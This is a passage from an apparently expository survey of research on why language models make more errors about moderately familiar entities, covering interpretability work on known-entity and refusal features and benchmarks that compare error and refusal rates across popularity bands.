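Steering tests whether a feature affects what the model does. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the list, replacing *x* with *x* + α*d<sub>j</sub>*, and checks whether the reply changes. A positive α makes the feature more active, and a negative α less active.

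In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the replies about Andrej Karpathy and Josh Batson using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features activated or inhibited others as the model processed a single prompt. They drew the graphs from a replacement model, in which 30 million interpretable features stand in for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The replacement is imperfect, so each graph is a hypothesis about the real model. They tested these hypotheses by changing the features in Claude itself.

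### Signals for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to whether a model knows about an entity. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the base version of Gemma 2 complete statements about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

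They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. For each feature they calculated a separation score, which is the share of known entities that activate it minus the share of unknown entities that do:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that is active for every known entity and no unknown one scores 1. For features that detect unknown entities, the score is the same difference with the sign reversed. To find general signals, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One was active for Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men".

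The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Features for unknown entities were active more often for these titles, and features for known entities less often. These songs are the study's closest approximation to unseen entities, though some of the titles may have appeared in earlier text with another meaning.

Next, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity. Editing the model's weights so that no part of it could write in that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, so post-training seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already produced. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, showed similar but weaker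 effects.

Steering towards recognition by strengthening the known-entity feature had a much smaller effect, reducing refusals only slightly. The unsteered model already answered some of the questions, so refusals had less room to fall. In one example, the steering led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to answer about. This weaker result is the more relevant one, because the claim about half-known entities requires recognition to reduce refusals.

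The same signals affected how the model looks up facts. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and some carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attended more to the names of known entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even for known entities, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. A recognised name may therefore lead a model both to answer and to draw heavily on whatever it associates with the name, even if those associations do not include the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues did not test that combination.

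The study by Ferrando and colleagues is also an indirect test of the claim because it labels entities as known or unknown by what the model could recall. A name that appeared hundreds of times in its training data would count as unknown if the model had learned none of the tested facts. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, built a similar set with footballers in place of basketball players. They found that Gemma 2 2B could recall some of the tested facts but not others for 1,865 of 3,669 entities. Their test was lenient, since it checked mainly whether the right tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions. Ferrando and colleagues would have counted many of these entities as known, because they required only two correct attributes, however many others the model got wrong.

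### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how recognition and refusal interact within single replies. They started with the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. When a user asks which sport Batkin plays, features related to sport push the model towards naming one. A group of "can't answer" features pushes it towards an apology, and in this case the model apologises. The researchers chose that label because the features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information.

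Features that are active in nearly any conversation between a user and the assistant directly turn on the "can't answer" features, so declining appears to be the default. "Unknown name" features reinforce this default. They respond to the separate tokens of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names, which suggests that they too are on by default whenever a name appears. On this account, the model declines unless it has evidence that the name is familiar.

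When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. Little then counteracts the push towards naming a sport, so the model replies that Jordan plays basketball.

| Name | Known-entity and known-answer features | Reply | Effect of changing those features |
|---|---|---|---|
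| Michael Jordan | Active | Basketball | Inhibiting them sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" |
| Andrej Karpathy | Several active, but more weakly than for Jordan | A famous paper he did not write | Inhibiting them strongly enough produced a refusal |
| Josh Batson | No known-answer features active | Declined to name a paper | Activating them produced an invented answer |
| Michael Batkin | Too little activity to suppress the refusal | Declined to name a sport | Activating them produced a seemingly random sport, such as chess |

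The model refused to answer about Batson, one of the paper's authors, through much the same mechanism as for Batkin. Karpathy's name activated several of the same features as Jordan's, and these inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity and known-answer features for Karpathy, the refusal features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. This is the best evidence that recognition caused the false answer. Without this experiment, one could suppose that the model answered only because Karpathy's field has famous papers to guess from.

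The activation may be weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan partly because the question about Jordan asked for his sport and the one about Karpathy asked for a paper. The difference therefore does not by itself show that Karpathy falls halfway along a scale of familiarity. Comparing Karpathy with Batson avoids this problem, because both questions asked for a paper.

### What the circuit predicts

If recognition suppresses refusal, the number of errors depends on how quickly recognition and recall each improve with exposure. Let *R* be the share of entities at some level of exposure whose names are familiar enough for the model to answer, and let *K* be the share for which it also recalls the requested fact. Suppose that it recalls facts only about names it recognises and that every answer without the fact is wrong. Then

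$$\text{error per question} = R - K$$

In the terms used earlier, the attempt rate is *R* and the error per answer is 1 − *K*/*R*, so the error per question is *R* − *K*. For unseen entities *K* is zero, and the error per question is *R*<sub>0</sub>, the rate at which the model treats an unseen name as familiar. A model makes more errors about moderately familiar entities than about unseen ones when *R* − *K* for the moderately familiar entities is greater than *R*<sub>0</sub>.

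As an invented example, suppose a model treats 10% of unseen names as familiar and so answers questions about them. If it recognises 70% of moderately familiar entities but recalls the fact for only 20%, it makes errors on 50% of questions about them, five times the rate for unseen entities. If it recalls the fact for 65%, errors fall to 5%, half the rate for unseen entities. The prediction therefore holds only if recognition takes less exposure than recall, and the gap is wide enough that the model often answers when it recognises the name but cannot recall the fact.

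For facts that hardly ever appear in the training text, however, errors would rise with fame and then level off, without a peak in the middle, unless the model also has a signal for whether it knows the particular fact. For the footballer whose name appears 5,000 times and whose birthplace appears once, *R* may be close to 1 while *K* remains near zero. The model would make at least as many errors about a more famous footballer whose birthplace is equally obscure.

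*R*<sub>0</sub> is not always small either. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of made-up names. If they also answered questions about made-up names at that rate, half-known entities would draw more errors than unseen ones only if *R* − *K* exceeded it.

The circuit explains only how often the model tries to answer. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how confident Claude was when it attributed the paper to Karpathy, so the case does not show whether recognition also makes wrong answers more confident. The prediction also applies only to models that usually decline to answer about unfamiliar names, which the Bielik models do not do.

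### From one case to a general rule

Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but don't claim to show how common those mechanisms are. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. The reply about Karpathy is the only spontaneous error by the assistant that they examined in this part of the paper.

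The researchers also report that the experiments on refusal needed changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. In the paper's introductory example, they inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than switching them off. One refusal experiment failed because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. They conclude that the features they identified are only part of the mechanism.

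Strong interventions can change a model's behaviour through routes it does not normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested for this with the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. The features still separated known from unknown entities on data held back from the original search. Steering with them again raised abstentions, from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. But the original steering method adds a change about twice as large as the internal state it modifies.

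Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature at the name's last token to a value near the top of its natural range. Abstentions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Setting the feature to the much higher value reached by the original steering raised abstentions by 12 points. For comparison, they also set a direction for refusing instructions to a natural value. This raised refusals by 29 points, which shows that the method can detect an effect.

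They also copied natural values between paired questions about a known and an unknown entity. Gemma abstained 28 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. The edit closest to the claim about half-known entities gives an unknown name the value of a known one, so that the later layers process it as familiar. With Ferrando and colleagues' features, this edit cut abstentions by about 2 points for the unknown-entity feature and 5 for the known-entity feature, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

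A single feature may be too narrow to capture the whole signal, so Che and Li built a broader one from the difference between the model's average states for known and unknown entities. In Gemma, where the natural difference in abstentions between known and unknown names was 28 points, making unknown names look familiar cut abstentions by about 17 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the natural difference was 45 points, the same edit cut them by only about 3. Making known names look unfamiliar increased abstentions by about 40 points in Llama and about 7 in Gemma.

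Apparent familiarity therefore reduces refusals in Gemma, but the evidence for this in Llama is weak. The small effects could be underestimates, because each edit changed one layer at one token, and other parts of the model may hold the same information and compensate for the change. Outside researchers cannot run the same tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic keeps its weights private.

Other work also finds that recognition is easier to detect than to use as a control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) perfectly distinguished invented entities from real ones using Gemma 2 2B's internal state, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of questions about the invented ones. The direction that best separated the two groups was nearly perpendicular to the direction that produces refusals, at about 83 degrees. They caution that such an angle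 does not predict whether steering will work, so the failed interventions are more informative. Amplifying a feature for unrecognised names up to 50 times did not change refusals, and steering with a direction taken from the difference between real and invented entities led the model to invent more.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason. He again found a feature separating known from unknown entities, strongest in the middle layers, but steering it did not help the model decline at the right times. Switching off 200 features together raised the share of wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and cut the share of correct ones from 8% to zero. Removing refusals alone would not have reduced the correct answers.

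These results make a single on-off switch unlikely in the open models. Gemma and Llama still decline much more often when asked about entities they know nothing about. But the researchers sorted those entities by what the models could recall, so the difference does not show what happens when a name is familiar but the model does not know the fact.

### Whether recognition needs less exposure than recall

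Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues counted how often any name appeared in the training text. Testing the prediction requires such counts, because the band of errors exists only if models need less exposure to recognise a name than to recall facts about it.

The closest experimental support comes from Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models on these sentences and tested the models throughout training. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could supply it. At some stages they judged well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. The scoring gave equal weight to accepting true answers and rejecting false ones, so a model could not do well by accepting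 every answer.

The gap also reappeared when training moved on to unrelated facts. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the earlier answers but remained much better at judging them. Entities could therefore be half-known because of forgetting as well as a lack of text, if a model can no longer recall a fact it learned early in training but still recognises the name.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar order in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. With little coverage, the models could neither judge an answer nor produce one. With more, they could judge an answer but not produce one, and with the most they could do both. The researchers estimated coverage from the topic and the year. The experiments tested facts rather than names. Judging a fact requires a model to have stored something about it, but finding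 a name familiar does not, so recognising a name may take even less exposure, though this is an inference.

Brzezinka compared recognition with recall in the Bielik models, varying model size instead of the amount of exposure. Measurements of internal activity separated famous from obscure real names almost perfectly, even in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. But of 42 famous athletes, the models described only 0, 2, 10 and 19 correctly in all five attempts, from the smallest model to the largest. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The strict standard also rejected some replies because they were cut short, but by either standard the small models recognised many athletes they could not describe reliably.

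Approximate counts exist for recall. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 types of fact, such as which company a person runs. For some types, one simple calculation converts the model's internal state for any subject into its state for the answer. They tested each calculation by using it to edit a subject's state and checking whether the model then gave a different subject's answer.

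The edits worked consistently once the subjects and answers of a type of fact appeared together often enough in the model's training text, on average about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, about 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Their success correlated more closely with how often subject and answer appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subject appeared at all (0.66). The thresholds are averages over a whole type of fact, and the edits worked for some types below them, so they are not the minimum needed to recall any one fact.

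None of these studies gives a matching count for recognition, such as the number of mentions at which a known-entity feature usually becomes active. Galeone and colleagues come closest. They found that an internal signal in Gemma separates obscure real entities from common ones, so it reflects more than whether a name exists. But two groups are too few to show how the signal changes as mentions increase.

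Asking models whether they know a name is an easier but less reliable way to measure recognition. *When the Text Is Silent* found that three models claimed to recognise nearly all the public figures in its sample, even among the third with the fewest page views. The models also gave the correct gender and age of the people they recognised more than 97% of the time, so the sample probably contained too few obscure people to reveal a gap between recognition and recall, at least for such basic facts.

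Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew each entity and found that it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, likewise concluded that models' reports of recognising an entity reflect how widely known it is more than what the model can state about it. If models decide whether to answer in a similar way, a model would be especially likely to give false answers about widely known entities that it remembers little about. Li and Shi did not test that decision.

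For their main measurements, Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other entities. They invited the models to reply "unknown" and gave credit only for a specific correct fact that the question did not supply. The engineers named in the GPT-5 system card closely fit the description of half-known entities, because they appear in a long list of contributors with almost no information about each person. On average, 9% of the models earned credit for one of these engineers, compared with 40% for an ordinary working researcher. The score does not distinguish between a model that declined and one that invented a biography. Li and Shi also recorded how often models declined for each entity, so comparing these engineers with the fictional people in the same test could show whether bare mentions of a name make models more willing to answer.

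## Errors and refusals across popularity bands

If familiarity makes models more likely to answer, the effect should appear in ordinary question sets that are sorted by popularity and scored with refusals separate from errors. PopQA sorts its questions by popularity but counts refusals as wrong answers. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also sorts by popularity but counts refusals separately. It tested 16 models on 18,171 questions and is the clearest early test of the claim about half-known entities.

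### Bands cut at thirds of popularity

The questions cover films from IMDb, books from the review site Goodreads, academic papers and researchers, and entities of every kind from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues measured popularity by the number of votes for films, ratings for books, citations for papers, published works for researchers, and recorded facts for DBpedia entities.

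They then ranked the entities of each type by popularity and added up the scores, starting with the most popular. The entities that make up the first third of the total are the head, those that make up the second third are the torso, and the rest are the tail. In their example, 12 entities have a total popularity of 24. The head is one entity with a score of 8, the torso is three entities with scores of 4, 2 and 2, and the tail is eight entities with a score of 1 each.

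Real popularity is far more lopsided. The head of IMDb has 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million. The number of recorded facts in DBpedia varies less than IMDb votes do, and its torso has almost 1.3 million entities, or 16% of the total.

Each question comes from a template, such as who wrote a given book, and the researchers drew equal numbers of head, torso and tail entities for every template. Differences between bands therefore cannot come from a different mix of question types. The researchers instructed the models to answer in as few words as possible and to say "unsure" if they did not know. The two examples in the prompt asked for the capital of China and the capital of an invented country, and the sample answer to the second was "unsure". ChatGPT graded the replies, and its grades agreed with human checks on 98% of 840 answers.

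### Opposite slopes for GPT-4 and Llama 2

As entities became more obscure, GPT-4 answered a smaller share of questions wrongly, while Llama 2 70B answered a larger share wrongly. Sun and colleagues published the shares of correct and wrong replies in each band, so readers can calculate how often each model attempted an answer and how often those attempts were wrong.

| | Tail | Torso | Head | Most popular tenth of head |
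|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: attempt rate | 34.9% | 53.1% | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4: error per answer | 45.6% | 37.1% | 36.6% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4: error per question | 15.9% | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.4% |
| Llama 2 70B: attempt rate | 44.7% | 46.2% | 46.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2 70B: error per answer | 86.4% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 61.4% |
| Llama 2 70B: error per question | 38.6% | 33.0% | 30.3% | 29.7% |

From head to tail, GPT-4's error per answer rose by about a quarter, but its error per question fell by about a third because its attempt rate fell by almost half. Llama 2 declined slightly more than half the questions in every band, so its error per question rose along with its error per answer. A model that declines often fits the claim only if it declines mainly when the entity is obscure.

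ChatGPT, two Flan-T5 models and RWKV 7B resemble GPT-4 in error per question, while nine other models resemble Llama 2. The remaining model, Falcon-Instruct 7B, barely varies, with 56.7% in the tail, 57.2% in the torso and 56.0% in the head. Error per answer rises from head to torso to tail in all 16 models.

GPT-4 made more errors per question about torso entities than about tail entities, which supports the narrow claim as far as wrong answers go. Errors were even more common in the head, so they did not peak in the torso. The error rate fell only within the most popular tenth of the head, from 23.3% to 21.4%, and a drop of that size could easily arise by chance in a sample of about 600 questions.

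One change to the prompt gives some evidence that a model's readiness to answer determines how steeply its errors per question rise with popularity. Sun and colleagues replaced the example about China with an answered question from the same template as the test question, which left the model's knowledge unchanged. ChatGPT's attempt rate rose from 20% to 36% in the tail and from 47% to 63% in the head. Its error rate per answer rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points in each band, but its error rate per question nearly doubled in the tail, from 10.5% to 20.2%, and rose from 17.2% to 24.7% in the head. The head still had more errors per question than the tail, but by a much smaller proportion.

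These figures count wrong answers but don't measure confidence. Letting the models answer "unsure" should remove some of their least confident guesses. In a separate check on 150 questions, the share ChatGPT answered incorrectly rose by 13 points without that option. When asked again, ChatGPT changed only 1% of its replies, but this is weak evidence of confidence because the researchers used the models' most deterministic settings, which suppress variation whatever the model's probabilities are.

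### The peaks in the torso

For films alone, GPT-4's error per question was highest in the torso, and ChatGPT's peak was larger.

| Films only | Tail | Torso | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: attempt rate | 25.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4: error per answer | 57.4% | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4: error per question | 14.7% | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| ChatGPT: attempt rate | 18.2% | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| ChatGPT: error per answer | 64.8% | 26.3% | 18.3% |
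| ChatGPT: error per question | 11.8% | 16.6% | 11.5% |

Both models answered torso questions about as often as head questions but less accurately, and they declined most tail questions. If models need less exposure to recognize an entity than to recall facts about it, they should show this pattern, with errors peaking in the torso. Each band has about 1,030 film questions, so GPT-4's peak of two points is within the range of chance. ChatGPT's peak of almost five points is about three times its standard error, so chance is a less likely explanation. When Sun and colleagues reworded the film questions as sentences with a blank to fill, ChatGPT still made the most errors in the torso, at 14.3%, but the tail was close behind at 12.6%.

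Examples of a torso peak also call for caution because they are selected from many results. Error per question is highest in the torso in only seven of the 64 combinations of 16 models and four subject areas. One of the seven is ChatGPT on books, with 19.2% in the tail, 29.2% in the torso and 26.3% in the head. In three others, the torso figure is higher than the next band's by half a percentage point or less. Error per answer is highest in the tail in all seven.

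The three bands are also badly placed for finding a peak among films. Every torso title ranks in the top 5,000 of 7.5 million, so many of them are famous by ordinary standards. A model could plausibly have partial information about titles ranked between about 5,000 and 50,000, but these make up only 0.6% of the tail, so even a large peak in that range would hardly change the tail's average.

The measure of popularity also mixes famous and obscure people. IMDb has no votes for individuals, so Sun and colleagues gave each person the votes of the films they are known for. A crew member on a hit film can therefore rank with its stars. One question in the most popular tenth of the head is about the year Debbi Datz-Pyle, known for *The Matrix*, died, and GPT-4 declined to answer it. Such people may well be half-known entities, but errors about them count towards the famous end of the curve.

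GPT-4 declined 22.9% of the film questions in that top tenth. When the researchers asked for its best guess, it declined 14.6%, its correct answers rose from 63.5% to 68.8%, and its errors rose from 13.5% to 16.7%. These percentages fit a sample of 96 questions, in which it gave eight more answers and made three more errors. GPT-4 could therefore correctly answer some of the questions it had declined, though the added answers were less reliable than the rest.

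### Ten bands of Wikipedia topics

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from Meta, has enough popularity bands to plot a curve. For its PreciseWikiQA task, the researchers sorted about 45,000 well-written Wikipedia articles into ten bands by harmonic centrality, which is higher for pages that are fewer links away from the rest of Wikipedia. They drew 500 articles from each band and had Llama 3.1 70B write one question about a random section of each. They generated new questions for every run, so that models could not have memorised the test, and averaged three runs. In a manual check of 250 questions, 97.2% of the generated reference answers were correct.

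All the answers are in Wikipedia, which the researchers assume the models saw in training, so they call every refusal a false refusal. Their main error rate is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Multiplying it by the share of questions the models attempt gives the share of all questions they answer wrongly.

| Model | Refusal rate | Error per answer | Error per question |
|---|---|---|---|
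| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 43.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 40.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B made the fewest errors per question of the 13 models tested, though almost half of the answers it gave were wrong. Results also differed between releases of the same size. Per hundred questions, the later 70B model gave 32 more answers than the earlier one, with 22 more errors and 10 more correct answers.

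The published tables average over all ten bands, and the results by band appear only as graphs. Bang and colleagues report that Llama and Claude models declined more often on the most obscure topics, whereas GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo rarely declined in any band. They also report that error per answer was generally higher for obscure topics, including for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, but fairly constant across bands for Llama 3.1 405B.

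For some of the models, these patterns show roughly how errors per question changed with popularity. GPT-4o answered nearly everything, so it must have made the most errors per question on obscure topics. Llama 3.1 405B answered more often as topics became better known, while the same share of its answers was wrong, so its errors per question must have risen with popularity, as GPT-4's did in the earlier test. Claude 3 Sonnet declined more questions on obscure topics but also erred more often when it answered, and it is unclear from the description which effect was larger.

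Bang and colleagues do not describe a peak in error rate in the middle popularity bands for any model. A modest peak would be hard to detect in models that often decline to answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered an average of about 85 questions per band in each run, and probably fewer in the obscure bands, so the standard error of its error rate among answered questions in a single band is about 5 percentage points for one run and 3 for three runs combined.

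The choice of questions probably also flattens the curves. Centrality describes the whole article, but each question comes from a random section, and long articles on famous subjects contain many minor details. Some questions at the supposedly easy end therefore combine a familiar name with a rarely stated fact, such as who played the flute on "Living in the Material World". At the other end, even articles on obscure subjects had to be good enough for the collection, so the set has no entities that are likely to be unseen. The benchmark covers unseen entities separately, with invented names.

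In 2026, the 36 models that Li and Shi tested still fell into two groups. One often declined to answer, and the other never declined and always produced a confident-looking biography. Averaged across all 36 models, refusals were frequent for groups of entities that few models recognised and close to zero for those that nearly all recognised. Declining can reduce errors about obscure entities only in the first group of models.

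### Measurements without usable bands

Several recent studies measured both popularity and errors but divided the entities too coarsely to reveal a peak. The largest, *KGHaluBench*, scored 25 models on descriptions of random Wikidata entities. The researchers asked for three particular facts in each prompt and instructed the models to say so if they did not know the entity well enough. They estimated popularity from seven statistics, including page views and the number of linked entities, but used it only to weight the final score and published no error rates by popularity.

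The results show how a model can recognise an entity without knowing the facts about it. Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% of descriptions did not match the entity at all, compared with 12% for the larger proprietary models. In descriptions that did match, the share of requested facts that were wrong fell much less, from about 52% to 27%. The larger models therefore usually identified the entity, and most of their failures concerned details. The shares of wrong facts overstate how often the models made false statements, because the check also counted omitted facts as wrong.

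The combined error rate counts every fact in a mismatched description as wrong. By this measure, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 each got about 36% of the facts wrong in the descriptions they gave. GPT-4.1 almost never declined, so its errors also made up 36% of all the facts requested. Claude Opus 4.1 declined 37% of the time, which lowered its share to 23%. GPT-5 got 30% of the facts wrong when it answered and declined 10% of the time, so its errors made up 27% of all the facts requested. These figures are not split by popularity band, so they don't show whether Claude's refusals were mainly about obscure entities.

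Comparing only two popularity bands also can't show whether errors peak at moderate familiarity. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models choosing between two scientists erred less often when at least one candidate was in the top 1% by fame. This is consistent with errors falling steadily as fame rises, but the other 99% includes everyone from the moderately familiar to the almost unknown. Models also erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for the famous name would produce. For one setting of Claude, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the rest.

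Born and colleagues found almost no correlation between the frequency of a medical concept and the rate at which models invented a code for it. This result is consistent with frequency making no difference, but also with invented codes becoming more common up to a moderate frequency and then less common, because the rise and fall would cancel out. Dividing the same data into frequency bands would distinguish the two cases.

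### A peak between well-known and unanswerable questions

The most suggestive result comes from *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine small open models, with up to 24 billion parameters, on 1,080 questions in four zones. Zone A has real questions on more prominent matters, and zone B has real ones on less prominent matters. Zone C rewords real questions to make them harder, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer. The questions in zone D have no answer, mostly because they concern invented people, works and records. Each model was prompted to answer, abstain or refuse on policy grounds, and to state its confidence.

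The researchers published accuracy for each zone, but they reported abstentions on real questions only for zones A to C combined. Each range below therefore runs from the result if as many of those abstentions as possible fell in that zone to the result if none did. In zone D, any answer counts as an error.

| Error per question | Zone D (no answer exists) | Zone B (less prominent) | Zone A (more prominent) | Zones A to C together |
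|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 45–63% | 26–39% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 6% | 60–71% | 38–47% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | up to 69% | up to 54% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | up to 78% | up to 60% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | about 70% | 49% | 58% |

Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small made more errors per question in zone B than in zone A or zone D, however their abstentions were distributed across the zones. From unanswerable questions to prominent entities, their error rates rise steeply and then fall, as the claim predicts. Zone C is left out of this ordering because its questions are harder due to rewording, not obscurity. Llama 3 8B almost never abstained on real questions and seldom did on unanswerable ones, and its error rate falls steadily over the same range. The other two models made more errors on real questions than on unanswerable ones, but they abstained so often that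 the published figures do not show which of zones A and B had the higher error rate.

The peak disappears when errors are measured as a share of answers given. Every answer in zone D is wrong by definition, so the error rate there is 100% for any model that answers at all. On real questions, the error rate was 49% for Qwen3.5-9B, 54% for Mistral Small, 46% for Qwen3-8B, and about 59% for both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

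The peak in error per question is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because the unanswerable questions are easy to recognize from their wording. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the words and letter sequences in the questions. Given one question from zone D and one from the other zones, it would rank the zone D question as more likely to be unanswerable about 98% of the time. A model could therefore abstain because of a question's style rather than because a name is unfamiliar. A quarter of the zone D questions also leave out information that anyone would need to answer them. Excluding those, the zone D error rates are still only 10% for Qwen3.5-9B and 8% for Mistral Small.

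Zones A and B are also a poor measure of entity exposure. Many of their questions concern general science or common sense, and the answer to one sample question from the less prominent zone is Rosalind Franklin, a well-known scientist. The zones may also differ in subject matter, which strongly affects the results. Qwen3.5-9B handled 72% of the common-sense questions correctly but only 25% of the medical ones, counting correct abstentions. The grader accepted only listed answers and their variants, so it marked some correct replies to real questions as wrong. This error could not occur in zone D, where the grader checked only whether the model had abstained.

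Some questions in zone D come closer to half-known entities. They combine plausible elements from a subject into a relation for which no evidence exists, such as who received a named medal for a named radio series. Results from two models conflict on whether familiar parts make an answer more likely. Mistral Small answered 11 of these 75 questions and 2 of the 85 about a single invented entity or event, while Qwen3.5-9B answered 5 and 11 respectively. The names in the published examples of both kinds are mostly invented, so they were probably unfamiliar to both models.

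Prompt wording can decide whether a model appears to do worse on real or unanswerable questions. With shorter instructions, Llama 3 8B went from making more errors on unanswerable questions to making more on real ones, although its knowledge was the same. Its errors in zone D fell from 89% to at most 27%, while its accuracy on real questions fell only from 41% to 37%. Its abstentions on real questions rose to 6%, which leaves an error rate of about 57% unless it also began refusing on policy grounds.

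The models' stated confidence in this test differed greatly from their accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B was right in 50% of its answers, with an expected calibration error of 0.48. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 98%, and nearly all of its errors were confident ones. Its confident errors would then be more common in zone B than in zones A or D. Meng and colleagues did not publish confidence by zone, so this is an inference.

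All the mid-popularity peaks in these question sets are in error per question. In the published figures, no model's overall error per answer peaks in the middle. The notable peaks come from models that decline most obscure or unanswerable questions but answer most of the better-known ones. Among real entities, ChatGPT's peak on films is the best supported. Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small have much larger peaks, but these depend on invented questions. Models that answer nearly everything, such as the 2023 LLaMA models and GPT-4o, have the highest error on the most obscure entities by either measure.

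## Obscure real entities compared with invented ones

Asking a model the same questions about obscure real entities and invented ones is a fairer test than wording the questions differently for each group. No model can have learned facts about an invented entity, so an invented entity can stand in, with some reservations, for one that the training text never mentions.

### The matched questions in HalluHard

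Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind in *HALLUHARD*. Their benchmark mainly covers long conversations in which models must cite sources, but they added 350 short questions to test when models abstain and when they make something up.

The questions fall into seven categories of 50. Three of these, on geography, history and science, mix extremely obscure facts with fabricated ones. The comparison therefore uses the other four, which are fabricated artworks, niche artworks, fabricated research papers and niche research papers. The niche artworks are by lesser-known artists and appeared in local galleries. The niche papers have fewer than 50 citations, and one of the published examples has six.

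Fan and colleagues used the same templates for fabricated and niche items. For papers, they asked for the authors, their institution, the year, the journal or the DOI (a code that identifies a publication online). For artworks, they asked for the artist, the year, the medium, the museum department that houses the work, or the culture or period it comes from.

In both subjects, models abstained more often on fabricated items than on niche ones, and gave more wrong answers about the niche ones. Fan and colleagues call the gap pronounced, but they published each model's rates only as a graph, without the numbers.

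Even without exact figures, the higher error rate on niche items shows that models attempted more questions about them than about fabricated items. Every answer about a fabricated item is wrong, while some answers about niche items may be right, so equal numbers of attempts per question could not have produced more errors on niche items. This greater tendency to answer is the first step of the claim about half-known entities, and here it added more errors than any knowledge of the niche items prevented.

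The experiment did not measure confidence or include famous items, so it is evidence only about the rise in errors at the obscure end. The main benchmark could have extended the comparison, because half of its research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. But Fan and colleagues did not report error rates for the two halves separately.

### The "dangerous middle zone"

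Fan and colleagues suggest that a fabricated item does not appear consistently in a model's training text, while a niche one often leaves some traces there. They think these traces put the model in a "dangerous middle zone", where it has an incentive to guess because the guess might be right. The Decoder's news report on the study, *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, gives this as the reason for the result, but the study presents it as a hypothesis and did not count how often any of the items appears in training text.

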